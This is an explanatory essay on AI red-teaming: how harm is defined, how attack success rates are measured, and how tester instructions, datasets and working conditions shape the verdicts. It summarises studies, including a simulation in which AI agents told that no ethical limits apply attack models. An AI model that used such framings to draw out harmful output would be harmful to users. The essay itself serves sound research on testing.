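# Who judges harm in AI red-teaming, and how the judgement is made

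## What red-teaming is and where human judgement enters it

Red-teaming means testing a system by attacking it, so that its owners learn about its weaknesses before someone hostile does. In artificial intelligence (AI), it means trying to make a model behave in harmful or unwanted ways. A red-teamer might spend days typing requests into a chatbot, looking for a wording that gets it to produce racist abuse, instructions for a weapon or a convincing fake news story. The large AI companies red-team their models, and a US executive order of October 2023, since rescinded, gave the practice an official definition.

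A red-teaming test produces text or an image, and someone then has to decide whether it is harmful. Several people usually influence that decision, some of them long before the output exists. Different people, or the same people with different instructions, could often have decided otherwise.

### From war games to chatbots

The US military coined the term "red-teaming" for exercises in which some of its own forces played the enemy and probed its defences, according to *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024). Red stood for the Soviet Union, the presumed enemy during the Cold War, and the home side was the blue team. The practice of appointing an official opponent is much older than the name. *Friendly Fire* (Foreign Policy Research Institute, 2015), a review of a book on red teams, gives the example of the devil's advocate, a post the Roman Catholic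 hierarchy created in the thirteenth century to argue against candidates for sainthood.

Computer security borrowed the term "red team". The *red team* entry in the online glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, describes a group with authority to "emulate a potential adversary's attack or exploitation capabilities" against an organisation, for the benefit of the blue team that defends it. The group usually aims to gain unauthorised access to a specific physical or digital target, according to CSET (2025), a policy research centre at Georgetown University. With an aim this specific, evidence can settle most arguments about whether the attack worked. A copied file, for example, proves that the red-teamer got into the payroll database. People still exercise judgement in choosing the target and in ranking how serious the security hole is, but two competent observers with quite different values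 will agree that the break-in happened.

Few people in AI without a military or security background knew about red-teaming when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, according to *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025). Less than a year later, the hacker conference DEF CON hosted the largest AI red-teaming exercise at the time, and thousands of people signed up to test eight language models. CSET describes challenges such as getting a model to confidently give a wrong answer to a maths problem or reveal a (fake) credit card number. Participants did this by prompting, which means writing to the models in ordinary language, and didn't need to break into any system.

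In those two challenges, a tester can check whether the sum is wrong or the number is on the screen. Much of what companies now test for cannot be determined from a log file, such as whether a joke about immigrants is hateful or a sympathetic reply to a desperate user is dangerous. CSET's list of open questions in the field includes what it means to "break" a model and what should count as a failure.

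The kinds of harm have also changed. Security teams worry mainly about damage to an organisation, such as lost money or reputation. In *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) add the psychological and social harms that a generative model can do to its users, and advise red teams to consult psychologists or sociologists about them. They mainly argue that AI red-teaming is a branch of security red-teaming and should rejoin it, because a real attacker goes for the weakest link, whether that is a model or ordinary software. Opponents reply that AI systems are fundamentally different from other software, and that security practices would impose the wrong structure on a young field.

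This dispute affects the judging of harm mostly at the start of an exercise. Drawing on an earlier review of 99 papers about AI red teams and 69 about security red teams, Sinha and colleagues report that none of the AI papers described a pre-engagement stage, in which testers and client agree on aims and rules. Some AI teams may hold such talks without reporting them. Still, a team that has not decided beforehand what it is looking for will have to decide afterwards, when it has already seen the outputs. AI teams could usefully adopt this stage from security practice, which offers much less help with how to define harm.

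Some definitions of AI red-teaming stay close to computer security, and others go further. In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), Microsoft's red team describes the core of its work in security terms, as "emulating real-world attacks against end-to-end systems". *The Human Factor in AI Red Teaming* (Zhang, Milton and colleagues, 2024) quotes a broader definition, a structured process for finding "harmful capabilities, outputs, or infrastructural threats". This definition covers more of what AI red-teamers do, but it relies on the word "harmful" and leaves others to decide what counts as harmful.

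### The chain of decisions

Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues (2025), in *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, drew on 26 interviews and observation of three public events to identify four steps common to most exercises: organise a group of critical thinkers, give them access to the system, invite them to elicit undesirable behaviour, and analyse the evidence. They also ask who gets to define "undesirable". Several people do, at different points in the process. It helps to divide that process more finely, into scope, instructions, recruitment, rating, the settling of disputes, automation and the response to findings, and to follow a single output through every stage.

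Suppose a tester tells a chatbot that she wants to lose ten kilos before a wedding in four weeks. The chatbot replies with a cheerful meal plan that contains far too little food for an adult, then suggests that she see a doctor. Is the reply harmful?

The meal plan may never come up, because the organisers first set the scope of the test, usually with a harm taxonomy, a list of the kinds of harm the test covers. If the list has an entry for eating disorders, the meal plan is an obvious candidate. If the nearest entry is medical misinformation, the case is doubtful, since every statement in the plan might be true. If the list has neither entry, probably nobody asks the chatbot about diets. CSET points out that a company organising an exercise predicts how its model will affect the world, and that these predictions shape who joins the team, what scenarios it tries and what the developers do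 with the results.

The next step is to write the testers' instructions, which affect what they try. A tester told to imitate a malicious attacker has no reason to write about a wedding, but one told to imitate ordinary users, including users with a history of eating disorders, might do so early on. The instructions also determine whether that imagined history counts when someone assesses the reply. It matters in this case because a plan that is bad advice for other readers is dangerous to someone with that history.

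What testers can notice depends on who is recruited. Reading the same meal plan from a model, a dietitian would see at once that the portions are too small, while a security engineer might see a polite, helpful answer with a sensible disclaimer. A person who has recovered from anorexia might be struck most by the cheerful tone.

A rater then has to label the reply. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) separates whether the model did what the request asked from whether its output could cause harm, two questions that a label can conflate. The meal plan clearly does what the request asked, but whether it could cause harm depends on the circumstances. The rater must also decide how much weight to give the closing line about a doctor.

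If three raters review an output and two call it harmless, a majority vote would label it harmless. Adjudication would send the disputed output to another person for a ruling, perhaps a senior clinician, who might overrule the majority. The company could also record the split, on the view that disagreement among careful raters is information about the output.

No company can pay people to read every reply, so at some point companies use software to label them. A program that searches for phrases of refusal would mark the meal plan as a successful attack because the chatbot did not refuse. A classifier with no category for eating disorders would probably mark it as harmless. Whoever picks the software is choosing between these verdicts, perhaps without knowing it.

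Even if everyone agrees that the plan is harmful, the company still has to decide what to do about it. It could train the model to decline all questions about dieting, but that would fail the many people who ask for good reasons. It could have the chatbot ask about the user's health first. It could also give the finding low priority. An output that three raters and a clinician judged harmful may keep appearing for months if someone with authority over the product thinks other problems are more urgent.

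### Attack success rate

Companies and researchers usually sum up a round of red-teaming in one number, the attack success rate. It is the share of attempts that succeeded:

$$\text{attack success rate} = \frac{\text{successes}}{\text{attempts}}$$

The formula looks like a batting average, but someone has to decide what a success is. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, make this explicit. They write $J$ for the judge, which may be a person, a group of people or a piece of software. The judge takes a prompt $P$ and the model's response $R$, and returns 1 for a successful attack and 0 for a failure. Over $n$ prompts, with one response to each, the rate is

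$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} J(R_i; P_i).$$

So the numerator is the number of responses that a rater judged harmful. If one rater judges 30 of 200 responses harmful, the rate is 15%. If a stricter rater judges only 12 of the same 200 harmful, the rate is 6%, even though the model is the same.

Wan and colleagues illustrate the point with a request for fake news. The model answers with an obvious joke, a headline about a Tesla that runs on pizza, and adds that the story is untrue. A program that looks for refusals counts this as a success for the attacker. Safety classifiers may label the answer differently, depending on whether their categories include misinformation. A human reader may well conclude that the headline could not plausibly hurt anyone.

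Even a fairly accurate judge can mislead. Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish the judge from the true criterion it stands in for, which they imagine as an expert ruling on whether a response breaks a stated policy. Let $\alpha$ be the true rate of success under that criterion. The judge catches some fraction of the real successes (its true positive rate, TPR) and wrongly flags some fraction of the harmless responses (its false positive rate, FPR). On average, then, the reported rate is

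$$\text{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha).$$

In their example, two systems are equally unsafe, with $\alpha = 0.5$, and the judge is right 80% of the time on each, but the expected success rates are 46% for the first and 60% for the second. Those rates imply that the judge catches 76% of real successes and wrongly flags 16% of harmless responses on the first system, compared with 90% and 30% on the second. A reader of the published rates would call the first system safer, although the difference comes entirely from the judge's errors.

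This algebra assumes that a true criterion exists and that somebody has written it down. Chouldechova and colleagues find that studies seldom write one down, and without one a judge's verdicts can't be accurate or inaccurate. They also note that if an unsafe response were defined as any response containing the word "hibiscus", every rater would agree on every case, but the agreement would be useless. A usable criterion has to be clear and also has to capture something worth preventing, and people with different values disagree about what is worth preventing.

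Choosing which prompts to count in the denominator of the success rate also takes judgement. Chouldechova and colleagues examined an earlier study's 160 "harmful" prompts, each of which was supposed to ask for something that AI companies' policies forbid. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten prompts about political activities, they judged that complying with one would clearly violate OpenAI's policy, seven were borderline and two were plainly acceptable. A helpful answer to an acceptable question still adds to the success rate.

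Studies also differ in what they count as one attempt. Another study compared two attack methods on the same model and reported success rates of 89% and 31%. For the first method, the researchers drew 392 responses per prompt and in effect asked whether any of them succeeded. For the second, they drew one. Much of the gap could come from this difference, because a prompt with a 1% chance of working on each try has a $1 - 0.99^{392}$ chance, about 98%, of working at least once in 392 tries.

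Red-teamers often want only to show that a failure is possible, not to measure a failure rate. A single example is enough for this and avoids the problems of comparing rates, but somebody must still agree that the example is a failure.

### Values, labour and harm to workers

Gillespie and colleagues argue that the role of judgement makes red-teaming a sociotechnical system, meaning that how it works in practice depends on the people, jobs, rules and organisations around the technology as well as the technology itself. They conclude that computer scientists alone cannot study it properly. All four writers work at Microsoft Research, and Microsoft has its own red team. Their essay reports no new data and, by their own statement, uses no internal information from Microsoft, so it relies on reasoning and on the earlier studies it cites.

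The argument has three strands, the first of which concerns values. According to the essay, AI companies readily admit that their models will produce harmful content, but rarely discuss how they decide what counts as harmful or whether their teams are the right people to decide. Early red-teamers had to build their own taxonomies while designers were still unsure which harms to probe for.

The second strand is labour. Red-teamers may be salaried staff, outside experts, crowdworkers on short tasks or unpaid volunteers. Employees have job security but may be unable to refuse an assignment or speak publicly about their findings. A contractor at a distant vendor has fewer protections. The third strand is the harm the work does to red-teamers, who must imagine the worst a user could want and then read the model's output.

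These issues affect one another more than the essay explains. A worker who could lose her next assignment has little reason to tell a client that its definition of hate speech is wrong, and a worker numbed or distressed by months of abuse may rate examples differently than she did at the start. Both effects are plausible, but the essay doesn't measure either.

*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer and Sinha, 2024) argues in detail that red-teaming can amount to "security theater". The paper discussed above also reports this charge, but its own, more basic complaint is that outsiders know too little about the work to tell whether the charge is true.

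### How far the comparison with content moderation holds

To show where this could lead, Gillespie and colleagues turn to content moderation, the work of deciding which posts a social media platform should remove. Platforms realised they needed moderators only after users and the press complained. They first gave the work to their own engineers and other employees, who quickly recognised some harms but underestimated harms to women, racial and ethnic minorities, and people with stigmatised sexual or gender identities. In the earliest days the prevailing rule was "Feel bad? Take it down", so decisions rested on the gut feeling of whoever was on shift rather than on any public understanding of harm.

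Facebook soon outgrew that rule. In 2009 it drafted a rulebook of about 15,000 words so that different moderators would reach the same verdict on the same post. Written rules can make moderation much more consistent, but they do not answer the question about values. Even if moderators in Dublin and Hyderabad apply a rulebook consistently, they are still applying the judgement of the few employees who wrote it.

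Red-teaming and moderation involve similar values. Both use nearly the same categories of concern, such as graphic violence, hate speech, harassment, self-harm and misinformation, and in both cases companies began by working these out in private. *Organization Matters* (2025) describes the boundaries between red-teaming, auditing and moderation as increasingly blurred. The two kinds of work still differ, and some of the differences make the judging harder.

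A red-teamer working before release judges a reply that no member of the public has received, and so has to predict its harm, which depends on who would ask for such a reply and what they would do with it. A moderator judges something a person has already posted, with an author, an audience and often a complaint attached. If a moderator found the wedding meal plan in a forum for teenagers, they would have some evidence about its readers, whereas the person rating the test has only an invented persona.

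The red-teamer has also helped to make what she is judging. In *When Testing AI Tests Us*, Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2025) treat this as the main difference between the two jobs, since moderators mostly observe while red-teamers play a role and create the distressing material with the model. Their concern is mental health, but the difference also matters for the verdict. A red-teamer who has spent an afternoon coaxing a model has a reason to see the result as a success, whereas a moderator gains nothing if the next post turns out to be vile. Gillespie and colleagues note that in an early project at the AI company Anthropic, the same crowdworkers both attacked the model and assessed its answers.

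Red-teaming also differs from content moderation in who can contest a mistake and how far it can spread. Someone whose post a moderator wrongly deletes can protest, but when a red-teamer wrongly passes an output as harmless before release, nobody outside knows that a decision was made. If developers train the model on such labels, the error can reach everyone who asks a similar question. The absence of public complaints strengthens the essay's case for outside study, because such complaints pushed the platforms to act.

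Moderators' experience is least useful for weapons and hacking, where harm depends partly on whether the instructions would work. A chemist can judge that better than any panel of users, but someone still has to choose what counts as harmful. When Wan and colleagues wrote guidelines for their own labelling, they counted step-by-step help with weapons or hacking as harmful even if the steps would fail, but counted a fake news story only if it could plausibly do harm. They had decided to set a lower bar for labelling an output harmful when the request was more severe. A chemist asked only whether the recipe works would have labelled some of the same outputs harmless.

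## Choosing which harms to look for and what to tell the testers

The organisers of a red-teaming exercise have to decide which harms concern them before testing starts. They choose a harm taxonomy and a threat model, which states who might cause or suffer harm, by what route and with what means. They then turn these decisions, whether or not they have written them down, into instructions for the testers.

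A short taxonomy can leave out many harms. In a 2021 exercise, Meta's researchers asked crowdworkers to get chatbots to produce hate speech, personal attacks and profanity, according to *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026), which reprints the instructions. A crowdworker who stumbled on the crash-diet meal plan for the wedding would have had no category to put it in.

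A list of harms can also fail because its writers have never encountered the harm. *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026) concerns *jibangdae*, a derogatory Korean term for universities outside the Seoul area. Their graduates often face discriminatory screening when they apply for jobs, and employers may rate them below graduates of elite universities for identical performance. Most general taxonomies have an entry for stereotypes that would in principle cover this prejudice. But a tester who has never heard of it won't think to ask about it, and might not recognise it in an answer, because it looks like a fair judgement of academic merit.

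### Microsoft's scheme

In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, Microsoft's red team breaks every test into five parts: the system, the actor the testers imitate, the techniques they use, the weakness that lets those techniques work, and the impact. By October 2024 the team had used its approach in more than 80 operations.

Impact comes last in the scheme, but the team recommends starting there and working backwards to the ways someone could cause it. The team predicts impacts by looking at what the system can do and where people will use it. A small model with only basic knowledge of chemistry may not need a test for weapons advice. A model that summarises patient records can do far more damage than the same model helping someone write short stories.

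Microsoft's red team sorts impacts into security, such as stolen data, and safety, such as hate speech or content about self-harm. It defines the safety categories with Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI, following the company's standard. Microsoft's staff therefore write the list of harms that the red team uses to test the company's products. They know those products better than any outsider, but the paper doesn't explain how they choose which harms to include or whether anyone outside the company can propose one.

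The most useful part of the scheme for judging harm is the actor, who may be a scammer or an ordinary user with no bad intentions. Most safety research assumes an attacker. Microsoft's team thinks the same harmful content is probably worse when an ordinary user gets it by accident, and it has posed as users who were grieving, wanted mental health advice or spoke of harming themselves. In another test, which involved no attacker, the team asked an image generator for pictures of a secretary and a boss without specifying gender, made 50 images per prompt, and labelled the genders by hand.

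None of the five parts is reserved for the person who is harmed. This matters little when the actor is a distressed user, who is also the possible victim. In the image test, however, the actor is an "average user", and the stereotype harms people who may never use the product. Testers have to remember to include those people under impact.

A fixed list also covers only harms that somebody has already thought of. Microsoft's team considers finding new kinds of harm part of its job, and when models became more persuasive, it tested whether one could run a telephone scam. In January 2025 it was writing guidelines on harms to users' mental health with experts in psychology, sociology and medicine. These set out a scenario, examples of acceptable and risky replies, and the possible effects on the user, ordered by severity. Such guidelines would suit the meal plan well, because they could specify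 that the user once had an eating disorder and show how a good reply differs from a bad one.

All this is a company's description of its own practice. The team reports no comparison between operations that started from impacts and those that started from attack techniques, so its recommendation is sensible but untested advice from experienced people.

### What dataset makers count as a risk

Many researchers begin without a product or a group of users in mind. They write or borrow a dataset, a collection of prompts meant to draw harmful output, and run it against several models. Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 people who do this work for *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*. To find them, the team searched public platforms, identified 107 suitable people, ranked them by how often others had downloaded or cited their work, and invited 76. Of the 22 who accepted,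 12 had created their own datasets and 10 had reused existing ones. All had a background in computing, and 15 were PhD students.

Twenty of the 22 treated red-teaming as a search. One described the search space as every possible combination of text, which is far too large for anyone to cover. The aim is to find as many different failures as possible with reasonable resources, and the natural measures are the attack success rate and the variety of prompts. The other two treated red-teaming as detecting bad content, which meant contradictions in a dialogue for one and hate speech for the other. A researcher who works this way starts with a definition of what is bad and checks outputs against it.

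The search view makes some risks hard to see. A researcher can cover a huge range of wordings without covering a range of people, and the interviewees tended to assess risk for a generic population, without considering teenagers or older adults. Nineteen of the 22 also studied only single exchanges of one prompt and one reply. If the bride-to-be mentions her past anorexia in her first message and asks for the meal plan in her fourth, a researcher who tests only the fourth will see an ordinary question about dieting. Both interviewees who took the detection view worked with longer conversations, as did one of the searchers.

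Alvarado Garcia and colleagues attribute the split to training. They argue that people trained in reinforcement learning, where software learns by trial and error, bring its idea of exploration to red-teaming, while people trained in language processing bring the habit of classifying text. Researchers plausibly use the methods they know, but the interviewees' backgrounds fit this explanation only loosely. Only four gave machine learning or reinforcement learning as their background. Fourteen gave language models or language processing, and at least twelve of those fourteen still saw red-teaming as a search. A shared literature could explain the pattern equally well. One interviewee chose a dataset because earlier papers had used it, which allowed a fair comparison.

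People who reuse a dataset usually adopt its categories of harm too, and papers also tend to reuse existing criteria for scoring outputs. But people still choose which of a dataset's prompts to use. One interviewee took mostly prompts about illegal activity, which seemed "most important and most straightforward", and thought fake news about celebrities was less severe. Another removed 100 copyright prompts from a well-known dataset because he disagreed with what it counted as a copyright violation.

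Interviewees who built their own lists had more freedom, and their own outlook mattered more. One team testing for social stigmas asked people for examples, read papers, and kept only the stigmas that seemed reasonable to the team and to people living in the United States. That filter would probably have excluded the prejudice against *jibangdae*. Another interviewee fixed 22 categories before testing began, while a third collected real conversations and sorted them into six types of risk afterwards. Categories fixed in advance make results easier to compare, but testers may miss harms that nobody expected. Sorting afterwards can catch those harms but relies more on the sorter's judgement.

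None of the 22 had worked on red-teaming with experts from outside computer science, though one said that only a professional could assess whether instructions for making poison gas were accurate.

The researchers invited 16 people from industry but only three took part, so the interviews provide little evidence of how companies choose harms. A company's red team has a product, a legal department and complaints from users, any of which might force it to ask who could get hurt. Microsoft's account suggests that at least one company does ask. The split of twenty to two is not an estimate for the whole field either, because the researchers selected people for the popularity of their public work and left out datasets about security exploits and code. The study is still valuable because other researchers download these popular datasets, which spreads the makers' ideas of risk.

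### Thirteen ways in which instructions differ

Two teams with the same list of harms can give their testers very different instructions. Feffer and colleagues reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, 38 with human testers and 190 automated, and found thirteen dimensions along which the instructions varied. They then ran a simulation, described below, that covered only some of these dimensions.

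| Dimension | Range in practice | In the simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Domain | Any bad behaviour, or one field such as medicine | Varied |
| Length | One line to several hundred words | Measured |
| Examples | None to full worked examples | Measured |
| Definitions of harm | None to many categories with criteria | Measured |
| Expertise | Anyone to licensed professionals | Fixed |
| System and access | Chat window to direct software access | Model varied, access fixed |
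| Rules of conduct | Forbidden actions, or orders to ignore ethics | Kept from the original |
| Role | Prompting only, or also judging and reporting | Fixed |
| Evaluation | A yes-or-no flag afterwards, or scores during the attack | Fixed |
| Format of findings | Free text to a set form | Fixed |
| Time and budget | Thirty minutes to two weeks | Fixed |
| Timing | Together in one room, or separately | Fixed |
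| Incentives | Pay, prizes or appeals to public benefit | Not applicable |

In one early project, Anthropic asked crowdworkers to make an assistant "behave badly" and say "obnoxious, offensive, and harmful things". It suggested some topics but did not define harm, so each worker had to decide what was harmful. Other organisers have given testers categories of harm, with criteria for each. Two exercises could test the same system for the same class of harm but give testers almost entirely different instructions.

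The review also found that organisers give different instructions to people and to AI agents (software that carries out a task with some independence). They usually give people an objective and often a list of prohibited actions, whereas they give agents a role to play and often tell them that no ethical limits apply.

The review covers only what organisers have published. Some organisers withhold their instructions to prevent misuse, and others report red-teaming but do not describe the instructions. At live events, organisers may also have given spoken explanations of the task that do not appear in any report.

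### Forty-five sets of instructions and 22,500 attempts

To see whether such differences matter, Feffer and colleagues took five real sets of instructions written for people, from Anthropic, Meta, the *jibangdae* study, a study of professional security testers and a public competition. A language model rewrote each set for three domains of harm (autonomy, physical and psychological) at three levels of specificity, giving 45 sets in total. For physical harm, the broadest version named physical harm in general, the middle one named loss of life, and the narrowest added a particular poison.

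An AI agent then wrote 100 attempts from each set, and an automated method refined them. The researchers ran them against five models whose weights anyone can download, for a total of 22,500 attempts, of which 20,812 gave usable results. Another language model scored each response from 1 to 10, and the researchers counted a score of 6 or more as a success. These were the success rates:

| Property of the instructions | Success rate |
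|---|---|
| Specificity: broad / middle / narrow | 18.3% / 16.1% / 17.3% |
| Length: short / medium / long | 18.0% / 14.9% / 19.2% |
| Examples: with / without | 21.7% / 14.4% |
| Definitions of harm: with / without | 15.1% / 18.7% |

Raw rates like these can mislead if, say, the longer instructions happened to deal with easier harms. The researchers therefore fitted a statistical model in which $p$ is the chance that an attempt succeeds:

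$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \beta_{\text{specificity}} + \beta_{\text{length}} + \beta_{\text{examples}} + \beta_{\text{definitions}} + u_{\text{domain}} + u_{\text{template}} + u_{\text{target}}$$

The $\beta$ terms estimate the effects of the four properties. The $u$ terms allow some domains, original templates or target models to be easier than others for reasons unrelated to these properties. All four properties had statistically significant effects, with the strongest evidence for length and the weakest for definitions ($p = 0.042$).

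Overall, success varied little with the specificity of the instructions, but it varied more within each domain. As the instructions became narrower, success fell from 19.2% to 15.3% for autonomy and from 14.6% to 12.5% for physical harm. For psychological harm it fell from 20.7% to 16.0% and then rose to 22.7%. On the largest target model, success for physical harm dropped from 13.9% to 5.1% once the instructions named loss of life. Feffer and colleagues suggest that the model refuses explicit requests for something so severe but complies with vaguer ones.

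However, the levels differed in subject as well as precision. In the autonomy domain, the broad version concerned people's freedom to make their own decisions, the middle one concerned copyright and other intellectual property, and the narrow one concerned a long passage from a particular novel. Models' safeguards might be stronger or weaker for copyright than for personal freedom. Because each domain had only one subject per level, the experiment can't separate the effect of precision from the effect of subject.

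Long instructions had the highest raw rate, but short ones did best once the statistical model adjusted for the other factors. The researchers suggest that short instructions leave the agent free to use what it already knows and long ones give it plenty of material, while medium ones do neither. When they added an unnamed frontier model as a sixth target and analysed it alone, instruction length had no detectable effect ($p = 0.33$).

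Among the original five target models, switching from one to another typically changed the odds of success by a factor of about 1.31, and switching the domain of harm typically changed them by a factor of about 1.24. Feffer and colleagues conclude that instructions matter nearly as much as the model. But the choice of harm matters about as much as the choice of model only when the models are about equally easy to break. When their follow-up included the well-defended frontier model, the variance between targets rose from 0.074 to 3.035, which corresponds to a typical change in the odds by a factor of about 5.7.

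### Why a definition might lower the success rate

The result for definitions is the most surprising, because a tester who knows what to look for should find more of it. Feffer and colleagues propose that an example gives the agent a pattern to copy, whereas a definition sets the limits of a category and may prompt a refusal. An agent that borrows the formal language of a definition might write requests that the target model easily recognises as forbidden. A definition could also make the agent less likely to try requests near the edge of the category, where models may have weaker safeguards.

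The researchers acknowledge a simpler explanation. Only two of the five original templates, Meta's and the competition's, contained definitions, and those two differed from the other three in many other ways. Meta had told its crowdworkers to avoid clearly offensive words and to keep messages under 30 words. Some of the agent's first attempts from that template were hardly attacks, such as "I'm feeling really maxed out." From the competition's template, it produced requests for an explanation of climate change and for a coffee-shop logo. Off-target attempts like these would lower the success rate whether or not the instructions defined harm.

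The comparison is also flawed because at least some of the instructions in the "without" group had definitions. The language model that rewrote the templates received a definition of the relevant harm every time, but the researchers classified each rewritten set by its original template, assuming that rewriting preserved the structure. Anthropic's template, for example, had no definition, but one rewritten version of it, which the researchers print in full, explicitly defines intellectual property harm.

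A repeat of the experiment, in which a frontier model rewrote the instructions and wrote the attacks, gave weaker support. In the same kind of analysis, neither definitions ($p = 0.18$) nor examples ($p = 0.08$) had a significant effect. Both became highly significant after the researchers removed the term for the original template, which overlapped with these two properties. But without that term, the analysis treats thousands of attempts as separate evidence about definitions, even though they all come from five templates. The effect of definitions remains an open question, and the effect of examples is somewhat more likely to be real.

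Even if definitions lower the success rate, they may not make the test worse. Suppose one team makes 100 attempts and gets 30 harmful replies, all versions of the same crash diet, while another makes 100 attempts and gets 10 harmful replies of ten different kinds. The second team's success rate is a third of the first's, but it has given the developers ten problems to fix instead of one. *PersonaTeaming* (2025), a study of automated red-teaming, reports a similar trade-off. Software wrote attacks in the voice of invented characters, and when the characters were all ordinary users, the prompts were more varied than without characters but succeeded less often.

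A low rate can also mean either that the model is well defended in an area where the testers tried hard, or that the testers strayed from the subject, and the rate alone doesn't show which. In the simulation, one set of instructions on copyright led the agent to ask how to make illegal drugs. The judge scored whether a response broke ethical, legal or safety guidelines in general, so a harmful answer to that request could count as a success even though it wouldn't show how the model handles copyright. Chouldechova and colleagues call comparisons between such different quantities "apples-to-oranges".

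Feffer and colleagues use the rate only as a rough guide to where a method draws out harm. They recommend that organisers publish their instructions or, if the exact wording could help an attacker, at least describe them along the thirteen dimensions. This is good advice even if none of their four effects holds up, because readers learn very little from a company's report that it found almost no harmful medical advice unless they know whether it asked anyone to look for it.

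### Would people respond in the same way?

Every tester in the simulation was an AI agent. Language models react to small changes in wording, and even to formatting changes that carry no meaning, so the instructions were almost certain to have some effect. People might react less, or differently. For example, a crowdworker can ask about a confusing instruction or ignore it, and may hold back without saying so if an instruction seems distasteful.

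Some of the rewritten instructions would also have puzzled a human reader. One set asked testers to look for content about self-harm but kept the security study's permission to restart machines and its advice to notify a university contact. Others ended by referring to a card of hints but included only a placeholder for it. The researchers adapted real instructions so that each version would resemble something a practitioner might plausibly have written, and these versions do not meet that aim.

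The wording of instructions probably affects people too. Feffer and colleagues cite experiments going back to 1957 in which telling people to "be creative" changed what they produced, though the effect depended on the task and the rest of the instructions. But no controlled experiment seems to have compared different instructions for human red-teamers. A useful one would randomly assign testers to instructions with or without a definition, have them attack the same model, and have other people judge all the outputs by a single standard. Separate judges would matter because human red-teamers often label their own results, so a definition could change both what they try and what they count as a success.

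The closest evidence comes from *STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024), a Google DeepMind study with 225 human red-teamers and 8,360 conversations. A computer program assembled each tester's instructions from up to five parts: the rule to break, how hard to push, the kind of use to imitate, a topic of the tester's choice and, for hate speech and stereotypes, the group to target. The researchers then took samples of conversations from STAR, Anthropic's early project and the DEF CON event, and used software to sort them by subject.

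The testers largely kept to the subjects in their instructions. About 25% of the *STAR* conversations fell into a group concerned mainly with gender bias, compared with 4% of Anthropic's and 1% of DEF CON's. Requests for help with malicious acts made up 21% of Anthropic's conversations and 1% of *STAR*'s. Weidinger and colleagues argue that open-ended instructions don't lead to broader coverage, because testers left to themselves concentrate on other subjects. But the DEF CON testers may have been following instructions too. About a third of their conversations concerned maths, passwords or personal and financial data, and the event's challenges had included maths mistakes and credit card numbers.

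The researchers say that the comparison was not controlled. The three projects had different testers and tasks as well as different instructions, and any of these could have affected what the conversations were about.

*STAR* randomly set several parts of the instructions, including the group that testers had to target. Neither race nor gender alone made a significant difference to how often the model produced hateful or stereotyped output, but combinations of the two did. The model was more likely to repeat stereotypes about women of colour than about white men. A team that told its testers to target only a race or only a gender could have missed this.

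Weidinger and colleagues also included real conversations that users had flagged because a model behaved badly. About 30% of these concerned advice and recommendations, compared with roughly 1% of the *STAR* conversations and even fewer of those from the other two projects. Users flag replies for many reasons, and plenty of bad advice is useless rather than harmful. But the wedding meal plan was advice, and all three sets of instructions led testers mostly to other subjects.

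Test designers can bring ordinary life into a test by asking testers to invent the user they will imitate. In *PersonaTeaming* (2026), a follow-up to the study of invented characters, eleven industry practitioners tried this. All but one based a character on themselves, usually with hobbies such as cooking or hiking. When they wrote in the third person, they tended to describe people with special expertise. One participant said, "Writing 'I' felt too close and I kept pulling back." Eleven people are too few to establish an effect, but the remark suggests that asking for a character in the first or third person could change which harms a tester is willing to look for.

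## The people who do the testing and their working conditions

A tester's job affects which harms she looks for and whether she calls a result harmful. She may work for the company that built the model, advise it as an outside expert, take contract work through a data firm, or work for a firm that sells testing. These jobs differ in who pays her, how much she knows about the system, and what she risks by refusing a task or criticising the client.

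### Four kinds of employment

Gillespie et al. and Pendse et al. describe most of the conditions below. Outsiders know least about specialist testing firms, so the last row is based on how consultancies usually work.

| Arrangement | Who pays | Knowledge of the system | Refusing a task | Speaking publicly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salaried red team | The developer | Often detailed | May be difficult | Company norms and non-disclosure agreements discourage it |
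| Experts invited for one model | The developer, sometimes in credits or prestige | Whatever access the developer grants | Easier for people with another job | Agreements usually cover the weaknesses they find |
| Contract workers | A data firm or online platform, using the developer's money | Often just a chat window | Varies, and may cost them work | Often forbidden |
| Specialist testing firm | The client | Whatever the contract provides | The firm can decline, its staff perhaps not | The client usually controls the report |

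Salaried red-teamers usually understand how a model works, which helps them tell a real weakness from a glitch. Gillespie and colleagues warn that these testers may have little training in languages, history, law or ethics, and that their employers' incentives don't reward it. Such a team can judge a leaked password more reliably than a slur in a language none of its members speaks. Its members could also be reluctant to call a borderline output harmful because they know which product launch a serious finding would delay, although a team whose manager counts the failures it finds has an incentive to call more outputs harmful.

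An employee who thinks the company has misjudged a harm can report it internally, but if nothing happens, the employee has to drop the matter or go public. Shane Jones, a software engineering lead at Microsoft, came across disturbing pictures while volunteering to red-team Copilot Designer, the company's image generator. The prompt "pro-choice" produced violent scenes with demons, according to a CNBC report relayed by the Genetic Literacy Project. Jones had spent three months trying to resolve his concerns when his letters about them became news in March 2024, according to Fortune (2024). Microsoft replied that it appreciated his testing and had recommended its internal reporting channels. After the publicity, the tool appeared to filter its output heavily. Jones had another job at the company, so a full-time red-teamer might have had more influence, or more to lose.

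OpenAI consulted more than 50 outside experts before it released GPT-4 in March 2023. Most came from cybersecurity or from trust and safety, the departments that deal with abuse on online services. Experts can often judge an output in their own field better than anyone at the company, and a professor with a secure post can turn down a task without much worry. But the company chooses which fields to invite. If it invites nobody who treats eating disorders, no qualified expert judges the wedding meal plan. Gillespie and colleagues add that companies may reward experts with software credits, prestige or job opportunities instead of money, and an expert who hopes for a job has a reason to avoid conflict with the company.

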